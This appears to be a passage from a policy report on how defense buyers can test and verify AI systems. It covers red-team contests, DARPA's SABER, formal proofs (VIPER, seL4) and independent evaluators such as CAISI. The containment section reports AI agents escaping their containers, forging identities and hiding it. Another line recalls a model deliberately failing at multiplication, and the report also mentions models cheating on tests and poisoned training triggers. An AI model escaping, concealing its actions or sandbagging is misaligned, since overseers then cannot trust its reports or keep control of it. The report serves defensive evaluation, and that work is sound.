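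A buyer could turn the same exercise into an acceptance test at little extra cost. The same number of clinicians would test each model for the same number of hours, the organizers would count every attempt, and a separate panel would merge duplicates and grade the harm. A CDAO spokesperson told Vincent that the office was writing a playbook so other parts of the department could run their own crowdsourced programs. The playbook would be more useful to contracting officers if it included these rules.

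### SABER

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, is trying to build an exemplary AI red team for the battlefield through a program called SABER. The program is needed, according to DARPA's *SABER*, because nobody knows how much danger attacks on AI systems pose in the field. Researchers have known since 2014 that an attacker who controls an AI system's input can manipulate its output, but they have tested such attacks mostly in simulations or controlled physical settings.

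The program has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow a driverless ground vehicle as it crosses rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The attackers may combine physical objects, hacking, electronic warfare and inputs designed to mislead the AI. Only damage done through the AI counts, so cutting the vehicle's radio link would not count. The red team will also get different amounts of information about its targets so that DARPA can measure the effect of access, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

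Bastian, the Army officer who manages the program, gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 ÷ (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T is the time the attack took to create and C is its cost, both scaled to a common range, and the weights a, b and c sum to 1. Suppose the weights are equal, the attack halves the vehicle's speed, T is 0.6 and C is 0.4. Then R is 2. If the team later creates an equally damaging attack in half the time, R rises 25 percent, to 2.5. That would beat the program's target for the third experiment, a 20 percent increase over the first, even though the vehicle would be no more vulnerable than before.

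The formula therefore suits DARPA, which wants to improve red teams, better than it suits a buyer. An acceptance test would fix the time and cost in advance and measure only the damage. The slides also use the drone's mission failure rate to measure its performance under attack. Taken literally, this would lower the red team's score as its attacks improved, so the calculation should use the success rate instead.

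DARPA does not appear to have published results from either exercise by early December 2026. Some of the work began only this year. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in February, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. DOT&E and the NSA are among DARPA's partners, so the methods could reach official testers quickly, but they will be less useful for chatbots. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that industry was already working on generative AI, while SABER would concentrate on older kinds of machine learning built into battlefield systems.

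### Repeated attempts and clean results

An attack that rarely works can still be dangerous, because the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, an attacker has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, 63 percent in 1,000 and 95 percent in 3,000. In the contest with 13 models, each model faced an average of about 19,000 attempts. With that many attempts, even a model that failed only once in 10,000 attempts on average would have had an 85 percent chance of failing at least once.

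Gray Swan (2025), which hosted an earlier contest from March 8 to April 6, 2025, counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, a success rate of about 3.4 percent. If every attempt had that chance of success, 20 attempts would give even odds of at least one success. The prizes totaled $171,800, less than $3 per successful attack.

The formula can overstate the danger when p varies from system to system. Suppose half the systems yield to 0.2 percent of attempts and the other half never yield. The average is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of breaking into a randomly chosen system within 1,000 attempts is 43 percent, rather than the 63 percent the formula gives, because no number of attempts will break into the systems that never yield. The formula can also understate the danger, because attackers learn from their failures and can reuse an attack once they find one that works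 reliably.

If the red team finds nothing, the buyer can conclude only that this team, with this access and budget, found no attack that met the definition. Such an attack may still exist. By the 3/n bound, 3,000 failed attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 0.1 percent. At that rate, an enemy who made 3,000 similar attempts would probably get in. To be 95 percent sure that an enemy making 1,000 attempts has at most a 5 percent chance of getting in, the red team would need about 58,000 attempts without a success, and even those would cover only the kinds of attack the team thought of.

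Limiting the number of attempts is usually cheaper. Suppose defenders have a 1 percent chance of noticing each attempt and shutting the attacker out. If p is 0.1 percent, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or about 9 percent. The adversarial phase should therefore measure how quickly defenders notice an attack. It should also measure how much a successful attacker can reach, because a hijacked triage system that cannot send messages cannot leak anything by email.

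A clean result is also weak evidence that no one sabotaged the model before the test. Someone who tampers with a model's training data might plant a behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger, which a red team is unlikely to find by chance. *AI Integrity* recommends that government teams try to compromise models at leading companies, but acknowledges uncertainty about how to test for poisoned data in a model's initial training. For this threat, the buyer has to rely more on records of where the data came from and who could alter the model.

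### Human and automated attackers

Six people who each make 100 attempts a day would make 12,000 in a 20-day test, about a fifth of the 58,000 needed above. Attack software could make the rest overnight, but thousands of rewordings of one idea are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent attempts.

The closest comparison of people and machines comes from ordinary hacking. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) reports on an experiment in which Stanford and Gray Swan had AI agents and professional testers try to break into a working network. The best agent did better than most of the professionals, at a fraction of the cost. Gray Swan sells AI security services, so it has an interest in the result, and breaking into a network is a different task from making a language model misbehave. But models have improved a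 great deal since the experiment took place in 2025, so a buyer should assume that a capable enemy will use AI agents.

Automation is especially useful for retesting. Anthropic describes how the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used AI to imitate known attackers faster, so that defenders could adjust a network and run the same attack again. An agency could do the same after every model update, using a private library of attacks that had worked before. The 13-model contest suggests collecting attacks that beat the more secure models, because these were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true.

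Agencies still need people to look for new kinds of attack. CAISI notes that leading models increasingly resist known, fixed attacks, so a system that blocks every attack in the library may still be vulnerable to one its makers have not seen. Courtney proposes certifying low-risk AI, including chatbots, within 72 hours using automated security scans and performance tests. That is enough time to run the library but leaves people little time to devise new attacks. A chatbot that reads outside documents is exposed to hijacking, so an agency could let it start work after the scan but keep it away from those documents until a human team has finished testing it.

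### Keeping the test contained

Testing a model's ability to attack computers can put other people's computers at risk. The test machines should have no route to the internet, and someone outside the test team should confirm this before each run by trying to reach an outside address from the test machines. If the system needs public websites or software repositories, testers can supply copies, along with passwords that work nowhere else. A tester may have good reason to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, or to allow internet access to see how it behaves in normal use, but doing both at once removes two barriers that protect outside computers.

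Isolation can fail, so someone also has to watch the test. *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* (Croxton, 2026) reports that hundreds of AI agents worked together to escape their containers, the software enclosures meant to hold them, and disguised what they were doing. *AI agents conspired to hack into networks and steal data* (Tucker, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents with difficult missions forged identities, escaped their enclosures and tried to cover it up. Supervisors therefore cannot rely on a model's own account, or on logs that it can edit. They should record network traffic on a separate machine, have an automatic cutoff for any unexpected outside connection, and keep a person on duty who can stop the test without asking the vendor or the program office.

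The contract should also specify who reports an escape and how soon. The owner of the affected system needs to hear first, perhaps within 24 hours, because only the owner can look for damage and fix the vulnerability. The vendor and other agencies that use the model should hear next. Confidentiality terms must allow these warnings, and a classified program needs an unclassified notice ready to send.

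If a model escapes because the agency left an internet connection open, the agency should pay for the damage. The vendor should still be accountable for what the model did with that connection, because the networks where the agency plans to use the model will have configuration errors too.

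## Checking a claim of provable safety

A red team can try thousands of attacks and still miss one that works. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system meets its specification under stated assumptions. The proof covers every case in the model, including those nobody would think to try. The buyer still has to check how well the model matches the product and whether the specification rules out the harm they are worried about.

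### What a proof covers

Suppose a vendor has proved that its drone will stay inside a boundary. Ten times a second, the drone's controller uses a satellite navigation receiver to measure the distance to the boundary. If the reading is 45 meters or less, the controller brakes until the drone stops. The proof assumes that the drone never flies faster than 20 meters per second, that braking slows it by at least 5 meters per second every second, that the controller never misses a check, and that the receiver is never wrong by more than 3 meters.

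The longest distance the drone needs to stop is:

speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 meters

At the last check before braking, the reading was above 45 meters, so the true distance to the boundary was above 42 meters. The drone flew at most 2 meters before the next check. It therefore began braking more than 40 meters from the boundary and stopped before crossing it. This argument covers every route the drone could fly from a starting reading above 45 meters, which no program of test flights could do.

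Now an enemy broadcasts false navigation signals that make the boundary seem 60 meters farther away than it is. The controller brakes when the reading falls to between 43 and 45 meters, but by then the drone is at least 15 meters outside, and it stops 55 to 57 meters outside. The proof contains no mistake. The vendor proved that the drone stays inside if the four assumptions hold, and on this flight one of them did not. In general:

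P(drone leaves the boundary) ≤ P(at least one assumption fails)

If enemies send false signals on 2 percent of flights, the proof alone cannot support a promise better than 98 percent.

The specification can also be too weak. A drone that never takes off would meet this one, and so would a drone that crashes into a crowd inside the boundary.

### The VIPER microprocessor

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for systems whose failure could kill people. *Formal Specification of the VIPER Microprocessor in HOL* (Pygott, 1990) lists arming weapons, aircraft flight controls and nuclear reactor instruments among the intended uses. The designers, John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott, kept the chip simple so they could reason about it mathematically. It could not multiply or divide,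 and it halted when a sum was too large to store, whereas an ordinary processor would carry on.

*The VIPER Microprocessor* (Kershaw, 1987) states that even after someone proves a program correct, the result depends on the hardware meeting its specification, and either the program's specification or the hardware's "may still be wrong".

The team described VIPER at four levels. The top-level specification gave the effect of each instruction on the processor's memory and registers. The major-state machine broke each instruction into steps, such as fetching it and reading memory. The block model showed the main components and what each did, and the gate-level design was detailed enough to manufacture from. The team planned to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above. The table shows how far the work had gone when two outside specialists reviewed it.

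| Link | Work done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state machine | A complete proof, checked by computer | Any formal connection to the levels below |
| Top level to block model | A partial proof of more than 7 million steps | The final comparison of results, including those for addition and subtraction |
| Block model to gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns | Proof that the patterns covered every case, and a check of the whole arithmetic unit |
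| Gates to physical chip | Separate versions by different manufacturers | A formal proof, which is impossible for a physical object |

Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, worked on the first two links under a contract from RSRE. Cullyer had already written a proof of the first link by hand in three weeks. Cohn's computer-checked version, reported in *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (1987), took six months and more than a million steps of inference. It showed that Cullyer's proof was invalid because the description of the major-state machine contained errors. In one, the check for illegal instructions tested the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched.

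The manufactured chips did not have these errors, which was fortunate but also showed how loosely the proof was connected to the product. Cohn explains in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that the manufacturers seem to have worked from different design documents than the ones she verified, and that the chips were on sale before she began work on the block model. RSRE had supplied that model partly as a diagram. When she first translated it into logic, she swapped the names of two lines, got plausible results, and later found the mistake by chance.

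For the third link, the designers used a method they called intelligent exhaustion. For example, the output of an AND gate is 0 whenever one input is 0, so a single test with the other input marked "unknown" replaces two tests. For arithmetic, the method reduces the number of tests only slightly. Checking the carry from adding two n-bit numbers takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁺² patterns, or about 64 for 4-bit numbers and 17 billion for VIPER's 32-bit numbers. RSRE therefore simulated the arithmetic unit in 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments that the slices worked together.

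Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, of the Texas company Computational Logic, reviewed this work for NASA. They concluded in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991) that VIPER "has not been formally verified", although RSRE had simulated it extensively and checked it informally. They also found that the top-level specification left out resetting the chip and halting when memory fails to respond, so even a complete chain of proofs would not have covered some of the main safety features. Nobody had proved that the operation the specification called addition gave the right sum for signed numbers.

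Their company was developing a rival verified processor, but the British team largely accepted the findings. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of a draft. In his foreword to the published report, Kershaw acknowledged that claiming a proof of any physical device is not strictly justified.

In a 1987 paper, Cullyer and Pygott wrote that formal methods had been used "to prove that gate-level realisations conform to this top-level specification", but they also made clear that part of the chain was unfinished. Charter Technologies, a small English firm that sold VIPER's software tools under a contract with the ministry, dropped that qualification in its marketing. Cohn quotes promotional material, including a Charter publication of December 1987, that described VIPER as having "a proof that the chip conforms to"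 its formal specification. She warned that buyers who took such statements as assurance against design failure could suffer catastrophic results.

VIPER sold badly, partly because it was slow and customers preferred processors they knew. By 1991 one defense project had adopted it, and its only civilian use was controlling signals at automated railroad crossings in Australia. Charter sued the ministry in the High Court that January, alleging, among other things, that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested the suit, and Charter went into liquidation before trial.

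So no judge decided what counts as a proof. MacKenzie stresses that nobody had found a design fault in the chips. Specialists disagreed about whether the checking amounted to a mathematical proof. Logicians reserve the word for a series of steps that each follow an explicit rule. Most mathematicians accept a rigorous argument that persuades other experts, and by that standard Brock and Hunt were asking for more than mathematics usually demands. MacKenzie concluded that "proof" is "both a seductive word and a dangerous one", and that people need to understand which arguments count as proofs, for whom and in what circumstances. In *Proof and the computer* (1996), he urged specialists to resist the commercial and regulatory temptation to claim certainty.

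A buyer can avoid much of this argument by writing the table above into the contract. With the table in their contract, Charter and the ministry could have disagreed about whether a particular link was complete. An outside specialist could settle that question in weeks, as Brock and Hunt more or less did.

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that applying proof to software is a "category mistake", because programs run on imperfect physical machines. A reviewer who recounted the argument in American Scientist (2002) replied that more ordinary obstacles usually stop such proofs long before this one matters. VIPER supports the reviewer's point, since the work stopped for lack of time, money and theorems about strings of bits.

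### seL4 and the HACMS helicopter

In 2009, researchers at NICTA, an Australian research center, finished a much more complete proof for a kernel called seL4. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program on the computer can reach. The researchers proved that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as an abstract specification requires. Among other things, this rules out crashes and a large class of memory errors that attackers exploit. In the last stage of the proof, they found 160 bugs in the code, only 16 of which other methods had also caught.

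The first proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of low-level code were correct. The team published these assumptions and later removed some of them. By 2013 it had extended the proof to the compiled program for one type of processor, closing a gap like the one between VIPER's models and its chips. It also proved that a properly configured kernel prevents one program from altering or reading another's data without permission.

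That last result does not cover secrets that leak through timing. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, hardware flaws that let a program infer secret data from how long operations take on a processor. They affected many processors that can run seL4, even though the proofs contained no error.

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which began in 2012, tested whether such proofs help in a real vehicle. At the start, a red team easily took over an ordinary quadcopter. HACMS researchers then rewrote the quadcopter's software in languages that prevent common memory errors, and rebuilt the mission computer of Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter, around seL4. The kernel kept the helicopter's critical functions apart from less trusted software, such as its camera software.

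In 2015 the red team had six weeks to attack the Little Bird helicopter's system and started with control of the part that ran the camera. The team could not break out of that part or disrupt the helicopter's operation. A rebuilt quadcopter had earlier withstood six weeks of attacks by the same team, even though the team had its source code.

The researchers had proved that the kernel separated programs correctly, and the red team attacked that separation. The researchers had not proved that the camera software was secure, and did not need to, because an attacker who controlled it could not reach the flight controls. They also had not proved that the helicopter would fly safely in bad weather. Together, the proof and the attack make the result convincing. The proof covered every input to the kernel, including those the red team never tried, and the red team could have exposed a wrong assumption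 about the hardware or the configuration.

### What researchers can prove about neural networks

The code that runs a neural network may be short, but the network's behavior comes from numbers learned in training, so a verifier has to analyze the arithmetic. In the simplest networks, each unit adds up its inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. A unit that outputs zero is off, so a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off units. Verification software avoids trying them all by calculating the range of totals each unit can have for a given set of inputs. If a unit's total is always negative, the software can ignore the half of the combinations in which that unit is on.

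In 2017 researchers at Stanford used a tool called Reluplex on 45 networks of that size, built for an experimental system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching, the networks they checked never advise that no action is needed. For another property, they found an input on which a network gave the wrong advice. The proofs take the network's inputs as given, so they do not show that the sensors measure the other aircraft correctly.

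Tools have since handled much larger networks, mostly to prove that small changes to an image will not change the label the network gives it. One benchmark in the field's annual competition uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the benchmark's problems allow only one pixel to change.

For larger changes, researchers usually rely on statistical guarantees. They classify many copies of an image with random noise added, then calculate how far someone could alter the image without changing the majority vote. In 2022 a team led by Nicholas Carlini used this method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The classifier labeled 71 percent of the test images correctly with a guarantee against any change up to a size of 0.5, on a scale where changing one color value of one pixel from darkest to brightest counts as 1. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over the 150,528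 color values in a typical image alters each value by about a third of a step on a 255-step brightness scale. Painting a truck or parking it under a tree changes the image far more.

Proofs about language models lag well behind. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracy figures for 151 tiny networks of the same general type as language models, trained only to pick the largest of a few numbers. The models that agencies buy are vastly larger. A proof also needs an exact specification, such as "the label stays the same," and nobody has one for a sound intelligence assessment or a harmless answer.

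Vendors can prove things more easily about the ordinary software around a model than about the model itself. A vendor might prove that the triage system has no way to send data off the classified network, whatever its language model produces. This would greatly limit the damage from a hijacked model, though planted text could still hide an essential report. If a vendor describes such a product as "provably safe AI", the buyer should ask whether the proof is about the AI or the software that contains it.

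### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending the approach to powerful AI. It defines a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee must be quantitative, but it can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible.

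For the drone, the world model would cover wind, braking, navigation errors and enemy signals, perhaps with a probability for each. It needs only as much detail as the specification and the place of use require. Where the modelers are unsure, they should allow for more outcomes than will happen, for example by assuming the worst wind ever recorded at the site.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI program, with Dalrymple as the first director. In the program's plan, an advanced AI would help experts model one area, such as the balancing of an electricity grid, and then produce a controller for it along with a proof. In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a separate organization to develop the specialized AI, because commercial models were improving so quickly, and shifted effort to tools for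 writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. As of early December 2026, ARIA does not appear to have announced a guarantee of this kind for an AI system in everyday use.

Critics object that nobody can specify harm to people, or model the world well enough to predict it. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argued that chemistry, biology and human behavior are too complicated, and that modelers can rarely measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much about what will happen. In the triage system, a hidden report hurts someone only if an analyst would have noticed it, an official would have believed the analyst, and the warning would have arrived in time. A proof that the system causes no harm would need a model of all those people.

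Supporters reply that an AI could learn the world model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that a computer can analyze formally as they learn, and cites research where the gap between the learned model and the real environment could be measured. But if a model predicts each step correctly 99.9 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets 1,000 steps in a row right only about 37 percent of the time. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a system safe, because an error in an observation or in the system's memory can still lead to a dangerous decision.

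The objection defeats any claim that a general-purpose system is provably harmless, but it has less force against narrow claims. Engineers can model a drone's braking much better than an official's reaction to a warning. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly describes reliable models based on physical laws as hard to build, but notes that guarantees can apply to some parts of a system and leave people less to control.

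### Proofs written by AI

Proofs used to take so much work that few vendors could offer one. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, or more than two for every 1,000 lines of code. Maintaining a proof takes still more work. BAE Systems' *DARPA Awards FAST Labs $6m PROVERS Contract* (2024) notes that engineers have to rewrite proofs whenever the code or specification changes. It announces the company's work on a program to make proof tools usable by ordinary programmers.

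AI is removing much of that cost. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project that produced computer-checked proofs of several difficult results in number theory, including Chen's theorem, which no public proof library contained. The project also connected a 1990 theorem about switching networks to a chip design. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the theorem, and other automatic checks confirmed that successive versions of the circuit were equivalent. VIPER's designers had relied on hand translations and incomplete simulation for similar steps.

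A buyer does not have to trust the AI that wrote a Lean proof. Lean accepts or rejects each step with a small core that applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so it will reject a made-up step even if the argument would sound convincing in English. A vendor that releases a new version every month might therefore be able to supply a new AI-written proof with each one.

Checking that a proof is valid does not show that its specification is right. Suppose a vendor claims to have proved that its triage system never hides an essential report. Senior analysts use judgment to decide which reports are essential, and no formula captures that judgment. The vendor might define an essential report as one that contains any of 200 listed words, and an AI could quickly prove that the system always shows such reports. The proof would be valid, but an adversary could still defeat the system by avoiding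 those words.

Proofs that are easy to produce could make buyers more gullible, because vendors will be able to attach thousands of valid theorems to a product, few of them about anything that matters. AI can help people judge a specification by translating it back into plain English or looking for possibly harmful behavior that the specification allows, but someone who knows the mission still has to decide whether that behavior is harmful.

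### A procedure for the buyer

The buyer should ask for the exact formal statement of the theorem and every definition it uses, and have someone outside the company restate it in plain English. The restatement should be specific. For example, researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and the nonprofit lowRISC recently verified CHERIoT-Ibex, a small processor with extra memory protection. According to Business Weekly's *lowRISC C.I.C. powers-up influential technology toolbox*, they checked that for any stream of instructions the processor performs the same memory operations as its specification. That description makes it clear that the result does not cover other properties, such as power consumption.

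The buyer should then check whether a bad system could meet the specification used in the theorem. If a drone that never takes off meets it, the buyer needs a second requirement that the drone complete its route. Similarly, if a triage system could meet its specification by showing analysts every report, the proof doesn't show that the vendor's system can sort reports.

**The buyer should recheck the proof independently.** Cohn, crediting a colleague, suggested that verifiers agree on a standard format so that one site could check another's proofs by machine. A computer can recheck a proof in hours even if it took years to write, so the contract should require the vendor to deliver the complete files. The buyer's specialist then checks them on a government machine, preferably with a second checking program as well, and looks for steps the vendor has left unproved.

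The specialist also has to look for statements the vendor has told the checker to accept without proof. These can be legitimate. *AI with Authority* mentions another team's project that openly takes two known theorems as axioms in order to prove a third. But a vendor could also use such statements to hide the hardest part of its claim. And if the assumptions contradict one another, anything follows from them. Paulson (2018) gives a hardware example in *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994)*. In the kind of logic used for VIPER, connecting power directly to ground amounts to assuming that 1 equals 0, so the circuit meets every specification, although the real chip would burn. The specialist can guard against such contradictions by finding at least one realistic situation in which all the assumptions hold.

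**List the assumptions.** Some are in the theorem and others are in the way the vendor modeled the product, so the buyer should ask separately about the hardware, compiler, sensors, users, surroundings and possible attackers. Each assumption needs a named person responsible for checking it. For the drone, the list might look like this, with each row supposing that the other assumptions hold:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Farthest the drone could stop outside | Field check |
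|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation error is at most 3 meters | False signals move the boundary by 60 meters | 57 meters | Broadcast false signals on a closed range and track the drone by other means |
| Brakes take off 5 meters per second every second | A heavy load and a tailwind reduce this to 4 | 10 meters | Brake from full speed with the heaviest load in strong wind |
| The controller checks ten times a second | A busy processor leaves a gap of half a second | 8 meters | Record the time of every check while all the drone's software is running |
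| Speed never exceeds 20 meters per second | A tailwind raises it to 25 | 23 meters | Fly downwind at full power |

**The delivered system should be the one the proof covers.** The vendor should show how it produced the delivered program from the verified code, and the buyer should compare the hash of the delivered files with the one in the proof report. For a neural network, the proof has to cover the exact weights and arithmetic the buyer will use. In 2020, two researchers at MIT found images that fooled networks in ways a verifier had wrongly ruled out because it ignored rounding errors. A vendor therefore needs a new proof after compressing its network to fit a drone's computer or making any update to the weights.

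**The buyer should test the proof's assumptions in the field.** These tests are ordinary experiments, so their results have error rates and depend on the number of trials. The buyer should concentrate on the assumptions that an enemy can influence, and can give the list to a red team as targets.

A failed assumption need not end the purchase. If the drone's brakes slow it by only 4 meters per second each second, it needs 50 meters to stop, so the vendor can make the controller brake at 55 meters from the boundary instead of 45 and redo the proof. The buyer loses a 10-meter strip of usable airspace. No margin is wide enough if an enemy can make the receiver report any position. In that case, the drone needs a second way to determine its position, and the vendor has to prove the boundary claim again with the new sensor in the model.

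## What independent evaluators can add

Few agencies employ specialists who can recheck a computer proof, attack a language model and design a blind test. An independent evaluator, a body that tests AI systems and is neither the vendor nor the office that wants to buy, may already employ them. It may also have tested the vendor's model before the agency asks. Its findings help the buyer only if it measured something close to what the buyer needs and was free to report a bad result.

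### The candidates

The US government's main evaluator of advanced AI is the small NIST center that caught models cheating on its tests. It began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. It published its assessments of particular models under the name CAISI.

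According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking. Slides from NIST (2026) show that it had agreements with three leading developers in March 2026. Such agreements give it access to models before and after release and let it attack their safeguards without breaking the terms of service. The center also chairs a task force that includes the War Department and the NSA, and it passes findings to national security offices. A military buyer may therefore have access to results that the public does not.

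Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also needs developers' consent to test unreleased models, but it has far more money than its American counterpart. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the institute's. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute.

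METR, a private evaluator and nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is best known for estimating the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Another private evaluator, Apollo Research in London, tests AI for deception. Its researchers ran the experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately failed at multiplication.

Federally funded research and development centers, which serve government sponsors under long-term agreements, are the independent evaluators closest to defense work. The Aerospace Corporation, which examined the FBI's Virtual Case File, runs one, and the Institute for Defense Analyses has long supplied analysts to DOT&E. Federal rules give these centers more access than ordinary contractors to sensitive government data and companies' proprietary data. In return, they accept limits on competing with private companies.

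| Evaluator | Main expertise | Secret work | Access to models | Money | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Comparing leading models; hacking, biological and chemical risks | Leads unclassified tests, with help from cleared agencies | Voluntary agreements; downloads of open models | US government | Commerce Department, with growing White House influence |
| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking ability and safeguards | Works with British defense and security bodies | Voluntary agreements; downloads of open models | British government | The institute and its department, within its agreements with developers |
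| METR and Apollo Research | Long tasks; deception | No public role in classified testing | Voluntary agreements; downloads of open models | Mainly private, with some help from developers | The evaluator, subject to confidentiality terms |
| Federally funded centers | Military systems and their security | Cleared staff and secure buildings | Whatever the sponsor's contracts provide | Mainly the sponsoring agency | Usually the sponsoring agency |

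### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

In spring 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published test results in which its V4 Pro model performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI had committed itself to the set of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. It ran the model on servers it controlled, with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to make sure that its setup worked. It then combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and

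P(model answers correctly) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the answers. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. A 200-point gap triples the odds of success, so Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

The formula assumes that a single ability explains success at hacking, mathematics and everything else. That is close to what a vendor of general intelligence wants the buyer to believe. The scores on individual tests are more informative. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro got 90 percent and Opus 4.6 got 91. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro got 44 percent and Opus 4.6 got 60.

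Contamination may explain part of that pattern. But V4 Pro also trailed by 14 points on a public set of hacking puzzles, so DeepSeek may have chosen to report the tests that favored its model. Either way, CAISI's results supported a weaker claim than DeepSeek's.

Z.ai released another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on June 16, 2026, calling it the strongest open-source model on standard coding tests and placing it roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that its ability to act as an agent rivaled that of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI agreed that the model was probably the best open model at coding but rejected the comparison with Opus. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 78 for GPT-5.5. All three models scored at least 95 percent on three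 sets of competition mathematics, so those tests could no longer separate them.

CAISI took care to be fair to Z.ai by using a prompt the company had supplied for the mathematics tests. Without it, the scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower. CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack GLM-5.2. None of 31 public attacks worked, but software that kept generating new attacks succeeded sooner against it than against the American closed models.

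Two other evaluators tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability. The British institute, AISI, gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.6, then four months old, but got only as far on a long simulated attack as a model almost seven months old. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a private company that tests AI security, also places GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6 but reports that it was less reliable.

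CAISI's own hacking tests produced the same result, and agreement among three evaluators is much better evidence than repeated runs by one. However, their results are not fully independent, because CAISI ran some of its tests with Inspect, software that the British institute created. A fault in Inspect could affect both governments' results.

The American government also has an interest in finding that Chinese models lag, and tracking competition with China is part of CAISI's job. The British results are a useful check. They put V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks and further behind on the long attack, broadly in line with CAISI's estimate. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result that favors DeepSeek.

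The most useful numbers in these assessments for a Pentagon office may be those for the American models, which CAISI included for comparison. The PortBench results include information about GPT-5.5 that OpenAI did not choose to publish.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that releasing it widely would be dangerous. The company started a project worth more than $100 million to help defenders secure important software first. Skeptics suspected the company was exaggerating, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

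UK AISI, the British institute, had tests ready and found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also had the model try to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

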